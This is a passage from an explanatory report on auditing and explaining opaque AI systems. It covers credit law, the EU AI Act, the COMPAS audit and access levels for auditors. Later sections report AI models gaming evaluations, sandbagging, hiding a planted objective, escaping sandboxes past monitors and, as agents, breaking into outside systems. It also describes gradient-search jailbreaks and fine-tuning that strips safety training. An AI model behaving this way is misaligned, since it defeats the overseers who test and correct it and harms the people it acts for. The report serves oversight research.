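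The judge did not order SAS to publish anything. He wrote that if secret algorithms are incompatible with due process, the proper remedy is to overturn the policy of using them and leave the trade secrets intact. The district settled in October 2017 and agreed not to dismiss teachers based on such scores as long as the teachers could not verify them.

The two rulings may be consistent, because the Wisconsin judges believed that the score had made little difference, whereas in Houston it could be the main reason for a dismissal. But a court that accepts a score because it was only one factor has to take the decision-maker's word for that, and people are poor judges of what influenced them. The Houston approach seems better because it does not require anyone to estimate how much a secret number mattered. It also gives the buyer a reason to demand access from the seller before signing a contract.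 Neither case would help the applicant whom a private bank refused, because due process generally restrains only the government.

### Specific reasons from American lenders

American credit law gives a rejected loan applicant a right to an explanation that the Constitution does not. Under Regulation B, which dates from the era of scorecards, the bank must give her the specific principal reasons for the refusal. It does not have to disclose its formula, but it cannot withhold the reasons as trade secrets, because Regulation B has no such exception. The duty applies whether or not a loan officer took part in the decision, so it covers many refusals that the European duty does not.

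The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal agency that interprets this law, said in a May 2022 circular that lenders could not excuse themselves by claiming their technology was too complicated or opaque for them to identify the reasons. In a footnote, it warned that post-hoc explanations only approximate a model, and that a lender must be able to validate the approximation, which may be impossible with less interpretable models. In a second circular, in September 2023, the Bureau said that a lender could not tick the nearest item on the standard form's list of common reasons if it did not reflect the real reason. For example, if a lender cut someone's credit because of where they shopped, a vague phrase like "purchasing history" would probably not be enough.

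Circulars of this kind set out an agency's reading of the law, and the agency can withdraw them without changing the law. The bureau withdrew 67 guidance documents in a single notice in May 2025. The duty to give specific reasons comes from the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, so it does not depend on the circulars. But without an active regulator, a lender has less reason to fear that anyone will question the reasons it gives. The applicant has no right to inspect the model and would normally have to sue to obtain evidence about it.

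A lender can meet the duty quite well with a readable model, but if the model is unreadable, the main reason in the letter may depend on which comparison case the lender chooses. The bureau's footnote addressed this problem more directly than most legal texts do, implying that some models may be unfit for lending because nobody can confirm the reasons given for their decisions.

### Articles 13 and 86 of the AI Act

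The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, adds two duties for "high-risk" systems, a category that includes most systems for assessing people's creditworthiness. Article 13 requires the company that supplies a system to design it so that the organisation using it can interpret its output. The supplier must also provide instructions that cover the system's accuracy, its known risks and, where applicable, any features that help to explain its output. Article 86 requires the organisation that made a decision to give the person affected, on request, "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision.

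The guide *EU AI Act Article 86* notes that this right covers decisions in which a human took part. Article 86 applies only where other EU law does not provide the same right, so it mostly fills the gap the GDPR leaves when a human, such as a loan officer, takes part in a decision.

Article 86 of the AI Act may require less than the GDPR, which requires an explanation of the procedure actually applied to the person's data. A bank might claim to satisfy Article 86 by writing that its system gave the applicant a high risk score, that the officer gave the score great weight, and that the applicant's recent defaults were the other main consideration. This explanation describes the system's role in the decision but not how the system produced the score, and courts have not yet settled whether the applicant has a right to know that.

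Both articles were due to apply from 2 August 2026. That July, the EU postponed much of the Act because technical standards were not ready. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) states that the delay covers sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter. It therefore applies to Article 13, which is in section 2, but not to Article 86, which is in the ninth chapter. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains that provisions the amendments did not postpone began to apply on the original date.

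| Provision | What it does | Applies to stand-alone systems from |
|---|---|---|
| Article 6 | Determines which systems are high-risk | 2 December 2027 |
| Article 13 | Makes suppliers inform the organisations that use their systems | 2 December 2027 |
| Article 26(11) | Makes those organisations tell people that a high-risk system is involved | 2 December 2027 |
| Article 86 | Gives people an explanation on request | 2 August 2026 |

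For high-risk systems built into regulated products, such as medical devices, the first two provisions wait until 2 August 2028.

For sixteen months, a bank may have to explain decisions made with an AI system whose supplier does not yet have to give it the necessary information. Applicants may not know they can ask for an explanation, because the duty to tell them about the system is also postponed. A bank could argue that Article 86 does not apply to any system before December 2027, because it covers only high-risk systems and the rule that defines them is not yet in effect. An applicant could answer that Article 86 refers directly to the Act's list of high-risk systems, which includes credit assessment, and that legislators would have postponed the article if they had wanted to.

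Older systems are a longer-lasting problem. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the high-risk requirements will apply to stand-alone systems on the market before December 2027 only if someone substantially modifies them after that date, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. If a private bank leaves an old scoring model unchanged, its customers could therefore go without the benefits of Article 13 for years, and the bank might argue that the exemption also covers Article 86. Lenders usually retrain their models as borrowers' behaviour changes, but it is unclear how much retraining counts as a substantial modification.

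### Orders to explain what nobody knows

The two banks that gave the same answer about birthplace would fare differently under these laws. The bank that had tested its model and filed the report away could try to claim secrecy, but in Europe it would have to show the material to a court or regulator. A regulator that asked for all tests of the model would get the report unless the bank broke the law. Legal duties are most effective in this case because the information exists, someone can produce it on demand, and the penalty for withholding it can exceed the benefit.

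The other bank has no report to hand over, and a duty to explain does not by itself require it to study its own system. But a regulator could use the Court of Justice's suggestion and tell the bank to rerun a sample of refused applications with different birthplaces.

No order can extract the reasons inside a large neural network in this way. The bank can truthfully tell the applicant that she would have succeeded without her defaults, which may be enough for her to plan her next application, but this describes how the network behaves, not the procedure it applied. If a court insists on the procedure, the bank is likely to commission a post-hoc explanation that sounds like a description of it. A judge can check a letter against the scorecard it was based on, but has nothing readable to check an explanation of the network against. The bank is therefore much more certain to be penalized for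 giving no explanation than for giving a false one.

A court could instead conclude that a bank which cannot give the required explanation must not use the system for such decisions. The Houston judge took roughly this view of public employers, and the American bureau's first circular suggested the same for lenders. The Court of Justice ruled out complexity as an excuse in 2025 but did not say what should happen to a company that cannot provide an explanation. A ban would be easiest to justify in consumer credit, where lenders can often use a readable model instead.

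Language models add another party, the developer. Suppose a European bank assesses applicants with a model rented from a developer that shows customers only summaries of the model's reasoning. The bank owes the applicant an explanation, but it cannot give a court the full chain of thought because it never received it. A data protection authority can also demand information from a company that processes data on the bank's behalf, so it could probably obtain the chain of thought from the developer if the developer had kept it. The authority would then have to find out whether the text accurately reflected the model's reasoning, and it would learn little if the model had done most of that reasoning without writing it down.

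## Audits without access to the reasoning

An auditor who can't obtain or rely on a system's reasoning can still count the system's decisions, experiment on it, examine its internals or question the people who built it. How much she can establish depends largely on which of these the owner allows.

### Levels of access

An auditor who has only outcomes, such as a list of the people a bank approved and refused, can compare how the bank treated different groups. She may not need the bank's cooperation if the records are public. Black-box access also lets her choose the inputs, so she can, for instance, change only the birthplace in a refused applicant's file.

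If the system is a language model, an auditor may get its written reasoning, though recent models write down less of it. White-box access lets her study the activations, switch off parts of the network or train it further. She may also get documents and interviews with staff, which can reveal what the developer knew and when.

| Access | What an auditor can establish | What stays uncertain |
|---|---|---|
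| Outcomes only | How often the system approved, refused or misjudged each group | Which factors caused the difference |
| Black-box access | How particular changes to an input alter the output | Behaviour on inputs that nobody tried |
| Written reasoning | Plans and considerations that the model wrote down | Anything the model left out |
| White-box access | Some of what the network represents, and what it can do after more training | A complete account of how a large network works |
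| Documents and staff | What the developer tested, found and decided | Whether the system behaves as the developer describes |

An auditor who has only documents has weak evidence, particularly if the system's owner writes them for publication. Bano and Zowghi (2026), in *AI Transparency*, examined 92 statements that Australian government agencies had published about their use of AI. Most agencies had followed the required structure, but the statements dealt less fully with what matters most to people who face a high risk from a system and have little control over it, such as benefits claimants.

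### The case against relying on black-box access

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that an informative audit requires at least black-box access. Auditors can query an AI system repeatedly at little cost and use the same methods however it works internally. They can also test cases that haven't come up yet and observe the system's real behaviour instead of relying on the owner's description.

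As far as the public knew in 2024, outside auditors of the most advanced AI models had worked mainly with black-box access, which let them query a model and see its outputs. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), Casper, Kolt and colleagues accept that queries are useful but think auditors need much more. Their basic objection is that an AI system has far more possible inputs than anyone can try, so an auditor who can only query it has to guess which ones will cause trouble.

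White-box access lets a computer do much of the search for inputs that make a model fail. It can use the weights to calculate how a small change to each part of an input would affect the output, then repeatedly change the input in whichever direction brings a failure closer. Against language models, this sometimes produces strings of apparent gibberish that make a model ignore its safety training and that a person would be very unlikely to type. Some of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 came from running such a search on an openly available model and then trying the result on the closed models.

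Casper and colleagues also give the example of an auditor who wants to know whether a chatbot panders to its users' politics. With black-box access, she can hold a thousand conversations and find no pandering, but the chatbot might still pander in the next one. With white-box access, she can train a simple program to tell from the chatbot's activations whether a user has revealed conservative or liberal views. If the program can't, the chatbot is probably not keeping track of this information and so can't be acting on it. This is stronger evidence than a thousand conversations without pandering, although the program might have failed because it was too simple. If the program succeeds, the auditor learns much less, because a chatbot can register someone's politics without pandering to them.

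An auditor who can train the model further can look for dangerous abilities that its developer has suppressed. Researchers have almost entirely undone the safety training of large language models by training them on a small number of harmful examples. This matters if the developer plans to publish the weights or let customers train the model, or if someone might steal the weights.

Access to the developer's documents and staff makes all these tests more efficient. If the developer shares its own test results, the auditor can concentrate on what the developer didn't test. Researchers with access to training data have also found problems directly, such as child abuse material that others had overlooked in widely used data sets.

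Most of this supports using deeper access to find faults, but the case for using it to rule them out is weaker. *Loss of Oversight*, the May 2026 AISI report by Taylor and colleagues, describes white-box methods as a promising fallback that is not yet mature enough to make up for losses elsewhere. Some developers have begun to use simple white-box methods in their products, while the more advanced ones remain experimental.

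### The security objection

Developers object that deeper access increases the risk of a leak. The objection is serious because a thief who copies the weights has the whole model and can run it without its safeguards. Some companies have also argued that auditors don't need such access. Casper and colleagues quote Google's claim, made while lobbying the EU over the AI Act in 2021, that there would always be better ways to verify a system's performance than reading its source code. They call the claim unsubstantiated.

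Casper and colleagues answer the security objection by proposing arrangements that keep the weights on the developer's computers. An auditor could send her analysis over a remote connection, and the developer's servers would run it on the model and return only the results. She could also work in a secure room at the developer's offices. The International Atomic Energy Agency already sends more than 300 inspectors to nuclear sites. Financial auditors handle confidential information under contracts and laws that penalise them for misusing it, and AI auditors could work under similar terms. Casper and colleagues add that employees may be more likely than auditors to carry know-how to competitors, because developers regularly recruit each other's researchers.

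The remote connection isn't completely safe. Some results combine weights with activations, and an auditor who collected enough of them might be able to reconstruct the weights. The developer therefore needs a way to object to particular requests, and an independent party has to decide whether each objection is genuine. Otherwise the developer could refuse any request that might embarrass it. Security is a good reason to control how auditors get access, but it seldom justifies limiting them to queries.

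### Counting outcomes

Suppose an auditor has nothing except a bank's decisions on 200 applicants. The bank approved 40 of the 100 who were born abroad and 60 of the 100 who were born in the country. She divides the lower approval rate by the higher one:

0.40 ÷ 0.60 = 0.67

US federal guidelines on hiring, adopted in 1978, generally treat a ratio below four-fifths, or 0.8, as evidence that a selection method has an adverse impact on a group. They don't govern lending, but the same calculation works there.

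The number of applicants also matters. If the bank had approved 4 of 10 and 6 of 10, the ratio would be the same, but a gap at least that large would appear by chance about half the time even if every applicant had a 50% chance of approval. With 100 in each group, a gap in approval rates that large would appear less than 1% of the time. The auditor must also know who belongs to which group. American lenders generally may not ask applicants their race except for mortgages, so investigators often have to estimate it from surnames and addresses.

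A ratio of 0.67 doesn't establish that the bank discriminated, because applicants born abroad might have had more defaults or lower incomes. The auditor could compare applicants with similar records, or check whether approved borrowers in each group repaid their loans. She can't check whether the applicants the bank refused would have repaid, since it never lent them the money.

### How reporters tested COMPAS

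The best-known test of this kind was of COMPAS, the secret score in the Loomis case. In 2016 reporters at ProPublica, a nonprofit news organisation, used a public records request to obtain the scores of people arrested in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014. They matched the scores with court records to see who was charged with a new crime within two years. Their article, *Machine Bias*, reported how often the score had been wrong about each group.

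| Error | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| COMPAS rated them medium or high risk, but they faced no new charge | 44.9% of those with no new charge | 23.5% of those with no new charge |
| COMPAS rated them low risk, but they faced a new charge | 28.0% of those with a new charge | 47.7% of those with a new charge |

Northpointe, the company that made COMPAS, replied that the score was equally accurate for both groups. Among defendants rated medium or high risk, 63% of black defendants and 59% of white defendants faced a new charge, so a given rating meant roughly the same thing for both groups.

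Both sets of figures are correct. Let p be the share of a group that faces new charges, V the share of people rated medium or high risk who do, and T the share of people with new charges whom the score had rated medium or high. Then the share of people with no new charge whom the score wrongly rated medium or high is

[p ÷ (1 − p)] × [(1 − V) ÷ V] × T

For black defendants, p was 0.51, V was 0.63 and T was 0.72, which gives about 0.44 (the table has 44.9% because these inputs are rounded). For white defendants, they were 0.39, 0.59 and 0.52, which gives about 0.23. If two groups have the same V and T but one has a higher p, the formula must give that group a higher rate of false alarms. In 2016 and 2017 several researchers proved that an imperfect score can't be fair in all these senses at once when the groups' rates differ. An outcome test therefore can't show whether COMPAS was fair until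 somebody decides which errors matter most. The groups' rates may also reflect biased policing, because they count charges.

ProPublica also tried to find out whether race affected the score. It found that black defendants were 45% more likely to get a medium or high score than white defendants of the same age and sex with similar criminal histories and later offending. In a 2020 article, *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction*, Cynthia Rudin, Caroline Wang and Beau Coker argued that this analysis rested on a wrong assumption about how COMPAS used age. When they tried to reconstruct part of the formula from the same records, the score didn't seem to change with age in a straight line, although its maker had described it that way. After allowing for a curve, they found that COMPAS did not necessarily depend on race except through age and criminal history.

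Rudin and colleagues blamed the mistake on secrecy, since nobody would have had to guess how COMPAS used age if the formula had been public. Their own reconstruction was also partly guesswork, because they lacked many of the questionnaire answers that COMPAS could use. But their criticism doesn't affect ProPublica's error rates, which the reporters got by counting, without assuming anything about the formula. Outcome records are good evidence of how often a secret system was wrong and about whom, but much less reliable evidence of the rule it followed.

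### What 300 clean tests establish

With black-box access, an auditor can run tests of her own. Suppose she changes the birthplace in 300 randomly chosen loan applications and the bank's decision stays the same every time. If the true failure rate were 1%, the chance of seeing no failures would be

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

A higher rate would make a clean result even less likely, so she can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1%. As a rule of thumb, the upper limit after a clean run is 3 divided by the number of tests.

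This may be reassuring enough for a bank with a few thousand applicants. But a language model that answers ten million requests a day could still fail 100,000 times a day at a rate of 1%. To show that the rate is below one in a million, the auditor would need about three million tests without a failure.

The calculation assumes that the tests resemble real use, because 300 applications from salaried workers reveal little about how the model treats the self-employed. The calculation also assumes that the system behaves the same way in testing as in use, which is usually a safe assumption for a scorecard.

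Volkswagen deliberately fitted its diesel cars with software that recognised official emissions tests from signs such as the position of the steering wheel. The software ran the pollution controls fully during a test and turned them down on the road, where the US Environmental Protection Agency said in 2015 that the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. More laboratory tests would have produced more good results. Researchers at West Virginia University exposed the discrepancy without reading any code, by fitting measuring equipment to the cars and driving them on ordinary roads.

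### Models that recognise a test

A language model can also behave differently in a test, even if nobody programmed it to. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) defines evaluation awareness as a system's ability to recognise when someone is testing it. A model may mention the test in its output or reasoning, or its awareness may be visible only in its activations.

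In a test by AISI, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which checks whether a model behaves as its developer intends. The results may still be accurate, because a model that suspects a test may behave exactly as it would otherwise. But with hardly any cases in which the model clearly suspected nothing, the auditor has little to compare the rest with.

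Some evidence suggests that models behave differently when they suspect they are being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave two Anthropic models a task that tempted them to take a forbidden shortcut. Telling the models in one added line that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour cut Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%. The earlier Fable 5.1 cheated 57% of the time without the line and 53% with it. An auditor whose test was as obvious as that line would have judged Fable 5.2 far more honest than it was without the line.

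The experiment took only a couple of days, and peralice calls the results very tentative. The model might also have taken the extra line as a hint that cheating was unwelcome, and followed it as an instruction. But either way, auditors would get an unduly good result unless ordinary users gave the same hint.

White-box tools can help detect awareness of being tested that a model doesn't mention. Anthropic used them to review transcripts of its automated audits of Mythos 5.2, and scored each transcript from 1 to 10 for signs that the model treated the situation as a test. According to cheema, 43% of the transcripts scored 6 or higher, which meant that the reviewers had connected this awareness to a particular choice the model made. The figure for Opus 5.5 was 36%. But Anthropic said little about whether awareness had made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. Its auditors could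 investigate this by suppressing the relevant activations and rerunning the tests.

Evaluation awareness has already limited what outside auditors can conclude. *where we are on evaluation awareness* recounts that Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, received early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 and saw so much evaluation awareness that it didn't expect to learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments. Apollo Research (2026) has since noted that, under the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, developers are to minimise the risk that a model deceives its evaluators, for instance by deliberately underperforming. The company uses this to argue for deeper white-box access, since queries alone can't easily distinguish a model that can't do something from one that is holding back.

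Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes. AISI has given a similar warning about its sabotage tests, which also cover a limited number of scenarios.

An auditor who cannot inspect a model's reasoning can examine what the model does for real users. A developer could give the auditor a random sample of real sessions in confidence, with personal details removed. This avoids the problem of artificial tests, but the worst behaviour may be too rare to appear in the sample, and it would be irresponsible to wait for catastrophes to happen in order to measure how often they occur.

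### How much oversight depends on current models

*Loss of Oversight* is the broadest survey of how these methods could fail. Taylor and colleagues interviewed 25 experts from AI companies, government, universities and nonprofits, and identified more than twenty ways in which oversight could get worse. Many involve the loss of properties that today's models happen to have. For example, current systems store their memories and communicate with one another in text that an investigator can read, but future ones might use numbers that mean nothing to a person. Future models might also keep changing their weights while in use, so that the model customers used in March would differ from the one an auditor tested in January.

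AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, a summary of the report, says that existing techniques largely work well on current systems. It warns that some oversight could disappear unnoticed because developers don't routinely measure the properties that oversight depends on. The experts disagreed about whether "honeypots", staged situations that tempt a model to misbehave, provide meaningful evidence. They also disagreed about whether watching a model's actions, and blocking or undoing suspicious ones, would be enough to prevent harm.

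AISI's December tests of an action-only monitor give some idea of what such monitoring can miss. The models had to escape from simulated sandboxes, environments that restrict what a model can reach and do. According to Phoenix, 45% of Mythos 5.2's attempts in the weakest sandbox succeeded without setting off an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. That calculation excludes the 64% of runs in which Mythos 5.2 refused, even though AISI tested a version with its safeguards turned off. The monitor caught nearly all the attempts that required the most complicated actions. Watching actions therefore seems to work better when misconduct takes many conspicuous steps than when a model can do it quickly.

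### A search for a planted objective

It's hard to measure how good an audit is, because nobody knows for certain what the auditor should have found. In 2025 Anthropic researchers got round this problem by deliberately giving a model a hidden objective. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* describes how they trained the model to please the automated graders used in training, even against the user's interests. They invented 52 quirks for these graders, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate, and trained the model on documents that described them. The model learned to exploit the quirks, including some it had seen only in the documents, and to avoid admitting its objective when asked.

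Four teams who didn't know the objective then had three days to find it. The three teams with access to the weights and training data succeeded, using methods that included sparse autoencoders, attacks designed to expose the objective, and searches of the training data. The fourth team, which had only black-box access and no training data, failed.

This result fits Casper and colleagues' argument very well, but the experiment was small. Only one team had restricted access, and it lacked both the weights and the data, so we can't tell from the game which it needed more. The researchers had also described the quirks in documents that the other teams could search. There might be no such documents for a model that picked up a bad objective by accident.

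In a harder game that AISI published in December 2025, auditors tried ten methods for detecting sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance on tests, but couldn't reliably distinguish the sandbagging models from the honest ones. The most promising method was to train a model further on a correct demonstration of the task, which usually brought out the hidden ability. But this also improved a model that the researchers believed was honest, so improvement wasn't proof of sandbagging. Together, the games suggest that auditors with deeper access find more but can still miss something a model's makers have worked hard to hide.

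### Evidence that only the auditor has seen

When an auditor works in confidence, the public has to judge the audit without seeing its evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is a recent example. METR wanted to know how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, since very fast progress could leave little time to make new models safe.

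Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes METR's unusually good access to Anthropic. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked there for eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

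METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast. It guessed that AI caused most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%.

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the report. It redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, and said it was removing "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the redactions included METR's analysis of what might slow progress. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. It also published a table of the important evidence that it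 could and couldn't discuss.

Readers can therefore see where evidence is missing and how much METR relied on it, and they can examine some of the rest themselves. Bot Mutiny reports that the main public measurement, an index of test scores, rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before. Other reasonable ways of analysing the scores gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. Someone who saw only the public figures could reasonably doubt that progress had doubled. METR is more confident partly because of material that readers have to take on trust.

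METR had seen Anthropic's private evidence and used it to correct the company's public account. In August, Anthropic had publicly described the speed-up from AI as significant but still less than twofold. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version was less definite. Anthropic's central estimate there was just below 2. It thought this was more likely too high than too low, but considered a figure above 2 plausible. METR calculated from the private data that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but thought Anthropic might already have crossed its own early warning threshold.

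METR's record also gives some reason to trust it, since it has published both favorable and critical findings about Anthropic's reports. METR (2025) reviewed an earlier report on sabotage risk and found Anthropic's redactions justified on balance. But in May, METR (2026) found that another Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because the report relied on a staff survey with too few respondents.

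The arrangement still depends heavily on Anthropic, which agreed to the review, supplied the data and decided what METR could publish. A company that disliked the result could refuse another review. Anthropic's stated reason for the redactions concerns rivals, so it doesn't explain why a government or a second auditor shouldn't read the full version. Mowshowitz would have preferred fewer redactions but accepts them as a condition of getting the report. He supports a proposal that Congress subpoena the evidence.

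### Proof that an owner followed its rule

In some cases, mathematics can replace part of this trust. In *Accountable Algorithms* (2017), Joshua Kroll and colleagues, a group of computer scientists and lawyers, proposed that organisations use cryptography to prove that they applied the same rule to everyone without revealing the rule. A bank with a secret scorecard could do it as follows:

1. Before it takes any applications, the bank combines its rule with a long random number and runs them through a hash function, which turns any file into a short code. It publishes the code. Nobody can work out the rule from it, and the bank can't find a different rule that produces the same code. Cryptographers call this a commitment, and it works like a sealed envelope.
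2. The bank makes a similar commitment to each applicant's data. It gives the applicant the random number for her own file, so she can check that the envelope contains the right data.
3. With each decision, the bank issues a zero-knowledge proof. This is a calculation that anyone can check, and it establishes that the committed rule, applied to the committed data, produces the announced decision. It reveals nothing else about the rule.

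If the bank had refused the applicant under a harsher rule than the one it committed to, it couldn't produce a valid proof. It also couldn't rewrite the rule after she complained. A court could order the bank to reveal the rule in private, and could use the published code to check that it was the original.

This proves only that the bank applied its rule consistently. A rule that takes 20 points off everyone born abroad would pass if the bank applied it to all of them. Kroll and colleagues point out that an organisation can also prove that its rule has a particular property, for example that it never uses the birthplace field. But somebody has to specify the property in advance, and a rule that never uses birthplace may still get much the same information from a surname. The proof also can't establish that the data are true, so if the bank and the applicant both overlook a default that belongs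 to someone else, the proof will confirm the wrong decision.

Producing a proof takes far more computing than making the decision. The extra computing is manageable for a scorecard but very large for a large language model. A plain commitment to the weights takes almost no computing, though, and would let a regulator who later inspected the developer's servers check that customers were using the same model the auditor had tested.

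Neither method would help with a model that behaves differently when it recognises a test, because its weights are the same whether or not it is being tested. Volkswagen could similarly have proved that its cars ran the same software on the road as in the laboratory, because that software included the instructions for cheating on emissions tests.

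## Rules for systems whose reasoning cannot be inspected

Suppose a bank lets an AI agent pay invoices for its business customers. The agent sends $400,000 of one customer's money to an account nobody at the bank recognises, and the money is lost. The bank has a record of the payment but says it has no record of the agent's reasoning. This may be true, because some models now do a good deal of work without writing anything down, or the bank may be hiding the text.

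When a bank's AI agent causes a loss and its reasoning cannot be inspected, a court still has to decide who bears the loss, and a regulator has to decide whether the bank may keep using the agent. Lawmakers and scholars have proposed four kinds of rule for such cases. The law could require developers to keep their models' reasoning readable, or it could keep unreadable systems away from serious decisions. Regulators could ignore the reasoning and judge systems by their results. Or the law could put the risk on whoever withholds the reasoning.

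### Requiring readable reasoning

*Suspicious Minds* (O'Keefe and Winter, 2026) argues that AI systems nobody can monitor undermine accountability, and that making models more capable must not reduce our ability to scrutinise them. It starts from the incidents of summer 2026. OpenAI's agents broke into systems at Hugging Face and at OpenAI itself, and researchers later found that OpenAI agents had also attacked RubyGems, a software service, in May. Anthropic's agents ran commands on outside servers and sent a false tip to a real police department. Google's Gemini broke out of a test environment and hacked several companies. According to LawAI (2026), the institute where O'Keefe and Winter work, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute announced serious failures to contain AI agents in the same period.

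O'Keefe and Winter call the Hugging Face break-in a conspiracy, a word that implies a shared purpose. Purpose matters in law because it can distinguish a theft from an accident. In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) had already warned that AI agents would increasingly be able to do things that would be illegal if a person did them. Mukherjee and Chang (2026) argue that the legal doctrines of guilty mind and guilty act break down when the actor is an AI system without legal personhood, and they propose a legal fiction to deal with its conduct.

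The agent's written reasoning might show that it misread an invoice, that it followed an instruction a thief had hidden in an email, or that it moved the money for some purpose of its own. The bank would need a different fix for each problem, and a different party might be liable in each case.

The July break-in is good evidence that written reasoning is useful. In its report on the incident, quoted in *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026), OpenAI estimates that its current system for monitoring written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents reached Hugging Face. The system wasn't running at the time. Investigators from METR and Redwood Research later spent six days at OpenAI, working mainly from about 1,300 transcripts and the agents' message board. They couldn't question the main model involved, which OpenAI said was unavailable even to its own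 researchers. Without the written reasoning, they would have had little evidence beyond the agents' actions.

Courts already judge people's intent without direct access to their thoughts, however. According to the legal site Just Security, American prosecutors can prove what a defendant knew or intended from circumstantial evidence, and sometimes by showing that the defendant deliberately avoided learning the facts. A court could try to judge an AI agent's purpose from its actions in the same way. But jurors can infer an agent's purpose from its actions much less easily than a person's, so they have a greater need for the text of its reasoning.

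A more serious objection is that readable reasoning can be false. *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch* (Brodsky, 2026) reports research suggesting that monitoring can fail when a model's reasoning is the main clue that something has gone wrong. If a law required only readable text, developers might train their models to write that text for regulators. The legal standard would therefore have to test whether someone who reads the reasoning can predict what the model does. Regulators would also need to keep some test cases secret so that developers couldn't train for them.

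Keeping reasoning readable may also reduce a model's performance. In *Policy Options for Preserving Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Delaney, Guest and Araujo call the overall cost to a developer, compared with the benefit to society, the "monitorability tax". They think models that don't reason in human language might perform about as well for less money. Suppose that keeping reasoning readable adds 20% to the cost of running a model. If two rival developers both pay this, neither loses customers to the other. If one stops paying and cuts its prices, the other has to follow or lose business. Both may end up abandoning readable reasoning even if they would prefer that everyone kept it.

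A single developer could probably keep its models' reasoning inspectable if doing so put it at only a small disadvantage, particularly if customers such as banks wanted models they could audit. If the disadvantage were larger, developers would need a law that bound their competitors too. The European Union could apply such a law to every model sold in Europe, including American and Chinese ones, but not to models that companies or governments elsewhere used only internally.

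An international agreement would be hard to check. Ansari rated twenty ways of governing AI systems while they run and found none adequate against a highly capable state that was running the system itself. Delaney and colleagues still recommend that governments start building the means of verification now, because these would be useful whatever the size of the tax. They also want outside researchers to develop ways to monitor new kinds of model, in case the effort to preserve readable reasoning fails.

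The dispute over OpenAI's Astra raises another difficulty in drafting such a law. In *Red Alert*, Marcus (2026) treated the reported move towards less visible reasoning as a safety red line, but OpenAI says it didn't intend the change. If that is true, a ban on deliberately making reasoning unreadable would not have applied, and only a measured minimum level of readability would have stopped the release.

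The nearest existing instrument is the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. According to TNW, developers under the code send the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises such models, the monitorability reports that Korbak and colleagues asked for. Signing the code is voluntary and is one way to show compliance with the AI Act. The reports let the AI Office see that a model has become harder to monitor and ask why, but they don't oblige the developer to keep the model's reasoning readable.

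### Keeping unreadable systems out of serious decisions

Cynthia Rudin wanted readable models for high-stakes decisions because explanations of unreadable ones can be wrong. A legislature could ban unreadable models from such decisions. The rule would be simple to apply, since a regulator wouldn't need to understand a network to forbid it. It would also give developers a commercial reason to work on readability, because banks and hospitals are valuable customers. The AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) lists financial services and critical national infrastructure among the high-stakes settings where people may use AI agents, and notes that the potential harm grows with an agent's access.

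Unlike a credit-scoring model, an agent that reads emails and invoices has no readable equivalent. If the agent were prohibited, the bank would have to go back to clerks, who also make mistakes and sometimes steal, so customers could end up worse off.

Serious uses are also hard to list in advance. The summer's incidents began in tests, which hardly anyone would have put on such a list. The EU's AI Act lists high-risk uses, which include assessing people's creditworthiness but not making payments. The bank's agent therefore seems to fall outside the list, even though it can lose more money in one night than a bad credit score would cost most applicants. The Act also doesn't ban unreadable systems from the listed uses, and the EU has postponed the duty to make systems for those uses interpretable.

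Lawmakers could avoid some of these problems by restricting what an unreadable system may do on its own, whatever the sector. For example, they could let the agent prepare any payment but complete only those below 10,000 dollars to accounts that the customer has paid before. A clerk would have to approve the rest, but she wouldn't need to understand the agent's reasoning, because she could compare the payment with the invoice and telephone the customer. If the agent handled 5,000 payments a day and 2% needed approval, the clerks would have 100 to review, few enough to check each one properly. Thieves could still steal smaller sums, but the rule would have prevented the loss of the 400,000 dollars.

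The closest proposal in the United States is Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, which he introduced on 3 December 2026, according to a release carried by Targeted News Service. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes it as a full licensing regime that would require developers of advanced AI to get approval before releasing a model. Independent organisations would test the models. A regulator with this power might refuse to approve a model because nobody could monitor it.

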